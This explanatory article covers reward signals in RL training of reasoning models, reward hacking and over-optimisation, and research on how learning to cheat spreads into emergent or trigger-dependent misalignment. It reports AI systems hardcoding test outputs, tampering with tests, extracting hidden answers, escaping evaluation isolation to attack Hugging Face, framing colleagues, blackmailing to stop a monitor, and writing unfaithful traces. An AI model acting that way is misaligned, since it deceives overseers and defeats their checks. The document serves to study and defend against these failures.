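| Signal | What it computes | Text it covers | What it stands in for | How it fails |
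|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match | 1 if the final answer equals the reference, otherwise 0 | Answer | Sound reasoning | Lucky guesses and errors that cancel out earn full marks |
| Test suite | Whether the code passes the tests | Code, by running it | Software that works | Code written for the tested inputs only, edited tests, copied solutions |
| Format | Whether tags mark off the trace and the answer | Tags | A readable layout | Tags around an empty trace satisfy it |
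| Language consistency | Share of the trace's words in the target language | Trace | A readable trace | Nonsense in the right language scores 1 |
| Helpfulness reward model | A predicted preference score | Final summary | What users would prefer | The policy learns the reward model's biases |
| Safety reward model | A predicted safety score | Trace and summary | Absence of harm | Harmful text that looks harmless to the reward model |
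| Rubric or model judge | A judging model's grade | Answer, sometimes with the trace | An expert's assessment | Convincing wrong answers |
| Teacher's token probabilities | $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_\theta$ for each token | Trace and answer | The way a better model would respond | Loops, filler and very short responses |

### How R1 added its rewards together

The last round of RL in *DeepSeek-R1* used the first six signals in the table. Its researchers write the reward as

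$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{words in the trace}}$$

The reasoning term applies to mathematics, code, science and logic questions, and the general term applies to everything else. Suppose R1 solves the school problem correctly in the right format, but 20 of the 200 words in its trace are Chinese. If the accuracy and format rewards are worth 1 each, and the language reward is the fraction of words in English, the total is 1 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.9. A wrong answer in the right format with an all-English trace gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.0.

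GRPO can make the language reward as important as accuracy, even when language scores differ only slightly. If four rollouts are all correct and their language scores are 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 and 0.98, the standard deviation of the rewards is only 0.01. Dividing by it gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the last two answers had been wrong.

The language reward and the safety reward model both score the trace, but the helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A reward on the trace can change what the model writes there, and so affect how reliably the trace records the model's reasoning. DeepSeek also assigned each general request to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so the reward for requests in the helpfulness set did not penalize a useful answer for being harmful.

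### The limits of rules

Answer matching works best when a correct answer is hard to reach by chance. R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a guess would get the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. Among sixteen guesses at a four-option question, about four will be correct, and GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before them. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so the choice of reward signal also limited what R1 was trained on.

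A rule can also reward a claim that it doesn't check. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward deliberately designed this way, which a model earns by declaring that a statement is derivable or a program is correct, without proof and whether or not the claim is true. If an honest counterexample earns the same reward, bluffing is the better strategy, because the model finds a counterexample only some of the time. The paper also cites an experiment in which GRPO with an outcome reward taught a model to answer "Unknown" to every question in a deduction task.

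Test suites for code are stricter, but someone has to write them. For R1's cold start, DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems whose official tests weren't public. One of its older models wrote programs that generated candidate tests. The researchers then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. The resulting tests catch the mistakes in the available submissions, but a policy that writes thousands of programs during RL may make other mistakes, or find ways to pass that no human contestant tried.

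### Four rollouts, one of them a cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designers intended. A programming version of the school problem illustrates it. The model must write a function that takes the number of music students and their share of the school, and returns the total number of students. Two tests check that the function returns 1,251 for 834 music students and a share of 2/3, and 400 for 300 music students and a share of 3/4.

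The policy writes four programs. The first divides the number by the share, which is correct. The second recognises the two test inputs and returns 1,251 and 400 without calculating anything. The other two programs fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 | +1 |
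| Program that special-cases the tests | 1 | +1 |
| First failure | 0 | −1 |
| Second failure | 0 | −1 |

GRPO reinforces the cheat and the solution equally. If a developer used these tests to filter distillation data for correctness, both programs would pass, and half of the student's examples for this task would be cheats.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) measures hacking as the gap between a proxy reward and a gold reward. In its programming environment, Countdown-Code, the model solves an arithmetic puzzle and returns its solution along with the test file, which it is told not to change. The proxy reward comes from running the solution against the returned test file, and the gold reward comes from running it against the original. For the four programs above, the proxy reward averages 0.5 and a gold reward that tried other inputs would average 0.25, so the gap would be 0.25.

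How common a cheat becomes depends partly on how hard the task is to solve honestly. For RL with a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{R/b}$, where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the penalty coefficient, so two responses with the same reward keep their original ratio. If a model at first solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts and cheats in 1%, about 5% of its successes at the optimum will be cheats. If the honest rate is only 0.1%, cheats make up 91% of the successes, and on an impossible task they make up all of them. When a cheat is the only success in a group of rollouts, GRPO reinforces it more strongly because it gives rare successes extra weight.

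### Reward models and over-optimisation

DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward, which it calls a preference reward, on another model's preferences. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of responses to 66,000 requests. To guard against known biases, the researchers had V3 judge each pair four times, with the order of the two responses chosen at random, and averaged the results. They also kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure that preferred and rejected responses were of similar length overall. The reward model then learned to predict V3's judgement, which served as a proxy for what people want.

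DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The training text for both reward models was at most 8,192 tokens long. Since the safety model also scores the reasoning trace, it probably had to judge some responses much longer than any in its training data.

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still fail under RL, because training searches for the responses it overrates. Suppose 20% of a model's responses are good and the reward model gives them 1. Another 1% are worthless but happen to exploit a bias, and get 2. The remaining 79% are worthless and get 0. The optimum for different strengths $b$ of the KL penalty is:

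| Penalty strength $b$ | Average reward | Good responses | Responses that exploit the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 39% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 53% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | 26% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The average reward rises all the way down the table, while the share of good responses rises and then collapses. This pattern is called over-optimisation, and the reward alone does not show when the share of good responses starts to fall. At first, the reward model is a useful guide because good responses are much more common than exploits. Later, most of the remaining reward comes from the reward model's errors.

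In one such run, described in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell as the helpfulness reward rose. The researchers call this reward hacking. The evidence is indirect, since the helpfulness model wasn't supposed to measure contest programming, and training on general requests might have made R1 somewhat worse at coding even with a perfect reward. In either case, the reward alone would not have revealed the decline.

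### A model as judge

A developer can also have a general-purpose model grade the responses, without training a separate reward model. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave a judging model the question and the student's Python program, and asked whether the program solved the problem. The judge could answer only "Yes" or "No", and the reward came from the probabilities of those two words. In the setting they used, it comes to

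$$s = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

with any score below 0.35 set to zero. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, the reward is about 0.67. The software never runs the program to compute this reward, so a wrong program that looks right to the judge is worth as much as a correct one.

To choose a judge, Shen and colleagues took 200 questions from each of two sets of school mathematics problems and had candidate models score one correct and one incorrect program for each question. The best judge, Qwen3-8B, gave the correct program the higher score 88% of the time on one set and 93% on the other. These programs were written before RL. RL rewards the student for finding the judge's mistakes, so the judge may be less accurate during training than it was in this test.

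DeepSeek gave the judge a reference answer when it filtered R1's fine-tuning data. This makes the judge's task easier, because without a reference it has to work out for itself whether the response is correct. When the policy is also the judge, as in DeepSeek-V4's training, a misconception that leads to a bad response could also lead the model to grade it highly.

### The teacher as a reward model

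In on-policy distillation, the teacher's probabilities serve as the reward. They measure resemblance to the teacher, which is only loosely related to correctness. Shen and colleagues also tested, on two sets of programs, how often a model gives a correct program a higher average log-probability per token than an incorrect one. Qwen3-8B did so 81.5% and 79% of the time, well below its scores as a judge. Gemma3-12B did so 49.5% and 64% of the time, so its probabilities were no better than chance on the first set. Distillation also subtracts the student's own log-probability, so this isn't a direct test of the distillation reward, but the teacher's log-probability can evidently be a poor guide to correctness.

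The teacher's predictions are conditioned on the student's text, so the student can indirectly influence its own score. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) calls this "student-induced teacher hacking" and measures it by repeating a passage in the student's response. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between the two models to a sixty-third of its original value. The teacher also became more certain of its predictions, assigning increasing probability to the loop continuing. This supports the earlier explanation of the collapse that Cui and colleagues observed, in which nearly every response ran to the length limit.

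Loops are the extreme form of a more general weakness. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a training run in which the student kept reasoning after reaching a valid answer, then began repeating words such as "wait". The teacher also gave these tokens high probabilities, perhaps partly because it tended to produce similar text.

The score can also favour stopping too soon. Suppose the first 50 tokens of a response restate the question and score −0.01 each, and the next 950 tokens contain the working and score −0.05 each. The whole response averages −0.048, but a response that stops after the restatement averages −0.01. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), some student models padded their responses until they hit the length limit and never gave a valid answer, and their average score kept rising as accuracy collapsed. Others ended up writing only very short, safe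 responses.

Two further problems are unrelated to length. First, the reward is noisy and unstable when the teacher is uncertain. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) showed this in a toy experiment in which the teacher spread its probability over five favoured options and the student could sample only from its own top ten. Second, the two models may divide text into tokens or mark the turns of a conversation differently. *What Broke & Why* warns that if the teacher and student use different markers, the software compares probabilities at the wrong positions without reporting an error.

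### Cheating by frontier models

The strongest current models also cheat, often enough to make their abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

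The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three treatments is neutral. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data on several long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes equates finding the answer with doing the work. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It concludes from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model is not far ahead of its competitors. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

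METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehaviour was, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse misbehaviour. METR might worry more about a future model that cheated much less visibly, since training could have taught it to avoid detection.

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. The attack seemed "primarily motivated by" working out how the automated scorer functioned rather than stealing the answers. Many of the agents most involved had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR cautions that it had to rely on AI agents for much of the transcript analysis,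 and that these agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but it also describes them reasoning at length about how to satisfy the scorer. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. This fits the arithmetic above, in which cheating becomes the main strategy where honest success is rare. The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version didn't do this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

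These were evaluations, so the agents earned no reward for cheating during the incident. But in a training run that contributed to the main model involved, complex forms of cheating had become more frequent and earned rewards, and OpenAI says this may have made similar behaviour more likely in the evaluation. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a review of past training records, without a comparison model trained on rewards that were harder to cheat. A tendency learned this way may also spread to behaviour that has little to do with passing tests.

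### Better tests

The most direct remedy is to add a test that the cheating program fails. If the school programming task had a third, hidden test with 120 students and a share of 2/5, the special-casing program would fail it and the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct program's advantage would rise from +1 to +1.73, and the special-casing program's would fall from +1 to −0.58.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on long software projects, uses several safeguards to keep agents from gaming the reward. Its graders hide the test cases and stop the agent's processes before computing a reward. For tasks about making code faster, they generate the inputs at grading time and use different inputs for correctness and speed, so that a function can't return stored outputs. The reward is zero if the build fails or fewer tests run than expected, because otherwise an agent could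 pass by preventing the tests from running.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) provides some figures on which shortcuts still pay. Its automated review covered the commands, file accesses and edits of agents working on software problems, where the average success rate was about 60%:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Success rate | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | −8.4 points |
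| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% | −12.7 points |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | +12.4 points |

These differences are associations, and agents may tamper mainly on problems they are already failing. But if the same differences held among rollouts for a single problem, GRPO would discourage the first two behaviours and reinforce the third. A copied solution is correct code, so testing the code won't expose the copying. The researchers cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it, but they conclude that securing the environment in advance can't completely prevent such behaviour, because it depends on how the agent chooses to look for information.

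It is also hard to know how much hacking remains. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites a finding that cheating alone can bring near-perfect scores on some major benchmarks. It proposes planting known loopholes in an environment so that a program can detect with certainty when a model uses one. This reliably counts how often the model uses the planted loopholes, but it might treat them differently from ones it discovers by itself.

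### Stopping early and staying close

To limit over-optimisation against the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek used it in only the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. Over the whole round, R1's score rose sharply on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a similar benchmark. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. R1 therefore seems to have improved on preference benchmarks without the loss of coding skill seen in the longer run.

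The preference gains should be read with some caution, because both benchmarks use a model as the judge, and DeepSeek had V3 produce its training preferences with a prompt in ArenaHard's format. The reward and the test may therefore share some biases. Votes by people are better evidence, and in January 2025 R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, in a ranking that adjusts for style and length.

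Early stopping works only if the developer has another measure that shows the turning point, as Codeforces performance did here. It also gives up any real improvement that further training would have brought. In the made-up example above, the best policy was good only 53% of the time.

A KL penalty limits over-optimisation in a similar way, by penalising the model for moving far from the reference model. In the same example, a strength of 0.5 gave a much better result than 0.1. But R1's penalty was very weak and its reference model kept changing, so it can't have offered much protection over a long run. A strong penalty also has a drawback for reasoning models. DeepSeek's researchers note that PPO's version, which penalises divergence at every token, may discourage long responses.

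The penalty helps even less against a cheat that earns exactly the same reward as a solution, because at the optimum the ratio of their probabilities is the same as before training, however strong the penalty is. If most of a model's early successes on hard tasks are cheats, staying close to the reference model preserves that pattern.

### Combining signals

Removing a reward that can be gamed can reduce hacking, but it also removes most of the benefit of training. In the Countdown-Code experiments of *Right in the Right Way*, 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. Models trained only by fine-tuning on these demonstrations, or only with a network that scored how closely outputs resembled them, hacked little but barely improved at the task. The paper therefore argues for combining demonstrations with a verifiable reward, so that the demonstrations show how a solution should look while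 the reward trains the model to succeed.

Shen and colleagues combined answer checking with model judges. Compared with answer checking alone, this raised accuracy in mathematics by 5 to 10 points for models with 125 and 350 million parameters, and by about 1.5 points for one with 6.7 billion. These accuracy gains don't measure hacking. They may also come partly from extra practice, because the judges allowed training on almost 400,000 additional questions without answers, while the main labelled set had 7,356.

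How a developer combines the signals also affects whether training reinforces cheating. Suppose a judge reads the four programs from the school task, gives the correct one 0.9, and gives the special-casing program and both failures 0. If the developer adds the judge's score to the test result, as R1's formula adds its rewards, the totals are 1.9, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages are then about +1.48, +0.35, −0.92 and −0.92, so training still reinforces the special-casing program, but less strongly. If the developer multiplies the two scores, that program gets 0 and its advantage is about −0.58. But multiplying also gives 0 to a correct program that the judge wrongly rejects.

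## How learning to cheat can spread to other behaviour

A program that special-cases two tests about music students does little harm by itself. The larger worry is that reinforcing it in training may also change how the model behaves in situations that have nothing to do with code. A base model has learned from its pretraining text which kinds of behaviour tend to go together, so rewarding it for cheating may make it act like the kind of agent that cheats.

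Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. In the 2025 experiment that gave the effect its name, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. These models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). When the training prompts asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes, the broad misbehaviour didn't show up on the standard test questions. The misbehaviour apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

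A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the policy's programs come from one of two characters. An honest programmer writes 99% of them and special-cases the tests once in 1,000 attempts. A cheat writes the other 1% and special-cases the tests half the time. The share of special-casing programs that come from the cheat is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83$$

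Rewarding these programs therefore mostly strengthens the character that cheats. If that character also influences the model's answers about medicine or about how the model is supervised, those answers change too.

Some evidence supports a looser version of this idea, although real models don't contain two neatly separate characters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified features in a model's internal activations that correspond to misaligned personas and influence how far misbehaviour spreads. Alternatively, the model may learn only a narrow habit, such as ending a program early whenever there are tests to pass.

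### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) set out to reproduce an Anthropic study. They used open models and software because outsiders can't examine the models and training environments in the Anthropic study. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They trained four models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion.

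The models had to solve programming contest problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not solve in a single try. A program could fool the tests in three ways: exiting early with a success code, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding a file that changes how the testing software reports results. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, and putting the reasoning in the right format earned 1. The RL algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

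RL can't reinforce an exploit that the model never tries, so the researchers taught the models about the exploits in two ways. In the prompted runs, they described the exploits in detail before each problem and told the model not to use them. In the document runs, they fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, blog posts and papers that described the exploits, then taught the models to follow instructions and ran RL without mentioning the exploits in the prompt. The two Olmo models began this process as base models, while the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's post-training. As a control, the researchers repeated the RL with the exploits disabled.

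They then gave the models six tests of misalignment and averaged the results into an overall score. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the responses against a strict rubric, because the original judges had sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misalignment.

Two of the tests, Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption, produced most of the signal. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which later adapted both, describes the scenarios. In Frame Colleague, the model assists a trading firm that will expand its AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking securities rules, and the model can fabricate a violation. In Monitor Disruption, the firm is about to introduce a system that can detect misalignment, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to stop the rollout.

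### Uneven results

All four models learned to cheat in the prompted setting at most strengths of the KL penalty. In the document setting, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models failed to. These are the misalignment rates in percent for the prompted runs that the researchers listed as the worst, and for all the document runs in which the model learned to cheat:

| Run | Overall | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
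|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B, no KL penalty | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Prompted, Olmo 7B, KL penalty of 0.02 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS 20B, no KL penalty | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B, no KL penalty | 6.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
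| Documents, Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The overall scores depend heavily on one test, Frame Colleague. The first Olmo 7B document run has the highest overall score in the table, at 12.8%, but its average would be 2.4% without Frame Colleague. The four tests in the table account for all of each overall score, so the two tests not shown must have contributed almost nothing.

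The comparison with the control runs is also mixed. In the document setting, the overall increase in misalignment was statistically significant for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, because the 7B control model had also drifted towards misalignment. GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat in the prompted setting with little increase in misalignment.

Training on the documents had already raised the overall scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL, though not those of the two smaller models. So a high score after RL can't be due entirely to rewards for cheating.

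Because of a configuration mistake, the models in a third set of runs had both read the documents and received the prompts. All four learned to cheat. One Olmo 7B model framed the colleague 71% of the time, while GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating only inconsistently leads to emergent misalignment. For comparison, they fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first produced emergent misalignment, and its overall score rose by only about 4 points. Open models like these may be hard to misalign in ways the six tests can detect.

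The test results fit a narrower version of the hypothesis better than a general change of character. Frame Colleague resembles the training task because its prompt gives the model a goal and an illegitimate way to reach it. A model could learn to take such shortcuts without becoming malicious in ordinary conversation, and the low rates on open-ended questions suggest that this is mostly what happened.

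The tests might also underestimate the problem. When the researchers told one of the misaligned Olmo 32B models that it was in an evaluation, its misalignment fell more than when they told it to behave well. The differences were small and the researchers tested only two models, so they are not confident in the effect.

### The KL penalty and unfaithful traces

Golechha and colleagues also compared two prompted runs of an Olmo model that differed only in the KL penalty, which was zero in one and 0.02 in the other. Both models learned to cheat at similar rates, but the traces were unfaithful much more often with the penalty. The model would work on the problem as if to solve it, then submit an exploit that the trace hadn't mentioned, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep the reasoning faithful to the output.

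A plausible explanation is that the penalty applies to every token, and the reference model gives ordinary problem-solving a much higher probability than a plan to use a forbidden exploit. The exploit itself may take only a line or two of code. The policy can therefore earn the full reward with little penalty by leaving the trace almost unchanged and cheating only in the final program. If so, a penalty meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour would preserve honest-looking reasoning without doing as much to prevent cheating.

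The researchers ran each setting only once, so they don't claim that the KL penalty caused the difference. The penalty also can't be the only cause of unfaithful traces, because Olmo 32B cheated without mentioning it in the accidental runs, which followed the document pipeline and had no KL penalty. The researchers suggest that silent cheating may lead to less emergent misalignment, because the model may have memorised the exploit instead of deciding to cheat each time.

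### Learning to cheat from examples

Distillation is supervised, so a student model can learn to cheat without earning a reward for it. Taylor and colleagues tested this in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) by fine-tuning models on examples of harmless cheating. In one example, the prompt is a request for a haiku about nature that will be graded on its syllables and number of nature words, and the response is little more than a string of words like "tree" and "leaf". The trained models also cheated on new kinds of tasks, and some of them, including GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The misaligned answers came mainly from training on the writing tasks, and training only on examples of cheating in code did not produce them.

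OpenAI's researchers found something similar with code. In an appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programs that changed, skipped or hardcoded the answers to tests. The resulting model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. But after looking for subtler problems, such as lying about the use of tools and sabotaging oversight, they concluded that learning to cheat does cause some misaligned behaviour. In these supervised experiments, cheating spread more readily to other cheating and deception than to open malice.

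Very few examples may be enough to start the process. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses the arithmetic-puzzle environment described earlier. The researchers first ran RL on eight instruction-tuned models, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 distilled examples before RL. Only about 190 of these examples (1.2%) contained cheating, but they strongly increased cheating during later RL. With the dataset size held fixed, the amount of cheating after RL depended strongly on the share of examples that contained cheating.

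A few bad examples from a teacher are a serious problem for pipelines that combine distillation with RL, because they can make a model tamper with tests occasionally, and RL can then reinforce the habit. A developer who checks 100 random examples from such a distillation dataset has a 30% chance of seeing no cheating.

### Permitting the exploit

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that it may cheat. In the example with two characters, the honest programmer thought special-casing the tests was wrong, so he rarely did it. If the prompt permits it, he might do it half the time, as often as the cheat does, and only 1% of the special-casing programs would then come from the cheat. Rewarding those programs would no longer favour one character over the other. The developer removes the permission when training ends.

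Jose and Stastny tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so cheating was usually the only way to pass. The training prompt described two exploits. In the inoculated runs, the prompt also said that the only goal was to pass and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They ran GRPO five times in each condition. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures, eight from simulated conversations with an automated auditor and two from their versions of Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague.

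Models that learned to cheat without being given permission to do so became clearly more misaligned, with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models, which had been given permission, also cheated, but their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Inoculation therefore protects against the spread of misalignment, but models still cheat and may even start sooner.

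The UK team had found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. It trained Olmo 7B with six wordings of the prompt, and all six runs led to cheating. Misalignment rates on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague were highest with inoculation prompts. But each wording was tested in only one run, with a KL penalty of 0.02, and the model's misalignment was low to begin with, so a benefit would have been hard to detect. Jose and Stastny's result is stronger because they repeated each condition and had a larger effect to prevent.

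A prompt only works if the developer controls the later training. Jose and Stastny therefore tested whether they could give the model the same permission in advance, as a belief. They fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses in training environments. This worked by every behavioural measure. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debates, and approved more of its own cheating.

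After RL, however, these models were more misaligned than those without the documents. Their scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, with no overlap between the two groups' ranges. The documents alone had already increased misalignment on Monitor Disruption, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. Adding an inoculation prompt during RL still helped, although one wording was unreliable.

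Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing association between cheating and bad character. To test this, they made another set of documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, the view that outcomes determine what is right. Models trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers after RL taught them to cheat, whereas the same RL without the documents made no meaningful difference. Synthetic documents could evidently create a new association more easily than remove an old one. They may even have strengthened the old one by mentioning reward hacking so often.

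The study covers only one model and one environment, and developers may train models on principles of conduct with far more text than the 200 million tokens used here. Even so, the study shows that a model's stated view of cheating can be a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will affect it.

### Misalignment behind a trigger

A model may also pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned models on bad examples, applied common remedies, and tested the results with and without cues from the training data:

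| Model and training | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
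| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A note about preparing a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

The misbehaviour was broad when the cue was present. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

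Mixing in good data therefore hid much of the problem, while adding good data afterwards removed most of it. The rate in the third row of the table is still about ten times the rate without the cue, but both are very low. Developers would have trouble finding such cues unless they knew which training examples were bad.

Inoculation prompts can become triggers for the behaviour they are meant to prevent. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, it behaved much better when tested without that instruction. But harmless instructions, such as telling it to be honest or seek the truth, brought some of the misalignment back. In an experiment on an unwanted persona, even a prompt forbidding unexpected characters could bring the persona out. The model had apparently learned to respond to the form of the training prompt as well as its meaning.

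Two features of reasoning training reduced this effect without removing it. The first is training a model on its own text. In one experiment, models learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions when a prompt asked for them. When the test included that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own responses also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B.

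The second is training on reasoning traces. DeepSeek-V3.1 learned the wrong answers from Qwen3-32B, and its rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when Qwen reasoned before answering and DeepSeek trained on the full traces. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the traces give innocent reasons for the wrong answers, such as that the user wants them. But the rate was still only 6.3% when they removed the reasoning and kept just the tags and answers. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the text of the traces, perhaps the format or a difference in the answers.

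All these experiments used supervised training, so their results apply most directly to distillation. RL with inoculation prompts trains the model on its own traces, which should make triggers weaker. Dubiński and colleagues leave a thorough test under RL to future work.

### Good behaviour can spread too

If training can strengthen a bad character, it might also strengthen a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested this at OpenAI. They generated realistic conversations that put fifteen traits under pressure, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one example, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier is real, and a good response withdraws the claim.

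These conversations made up 5% of an otherwise standard RL mixture. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of deception, reward hacking, health advice and other behaviour than a model trained on only the standard mixture with the same amount of compute. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the new model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

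Part of this result is unsurprising, because many of the evaluations measure honesty, which the training rewarded directly. A stricter experiment trained a model only on conversations about health. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that this model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating in code. This is nearly the reverse of emergent misalignment, since rewarding good medical conversations reduced cheating in programming.

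The trained model also resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona, but still responded to helpful instructions. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, it kept much more of its good behaviour outside medicine than a comparison model did. But that comparison model had received no RL, so ordinary RL might explain some of the protection.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether models that behave well on one evaluation tend to behave well on others, as they should if a general character governs behaviour. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, though this was more than chance would produce. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Most of the variation between models was therefore specific to particular kinds of tests, as was the misalignment in the UK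 experiment.

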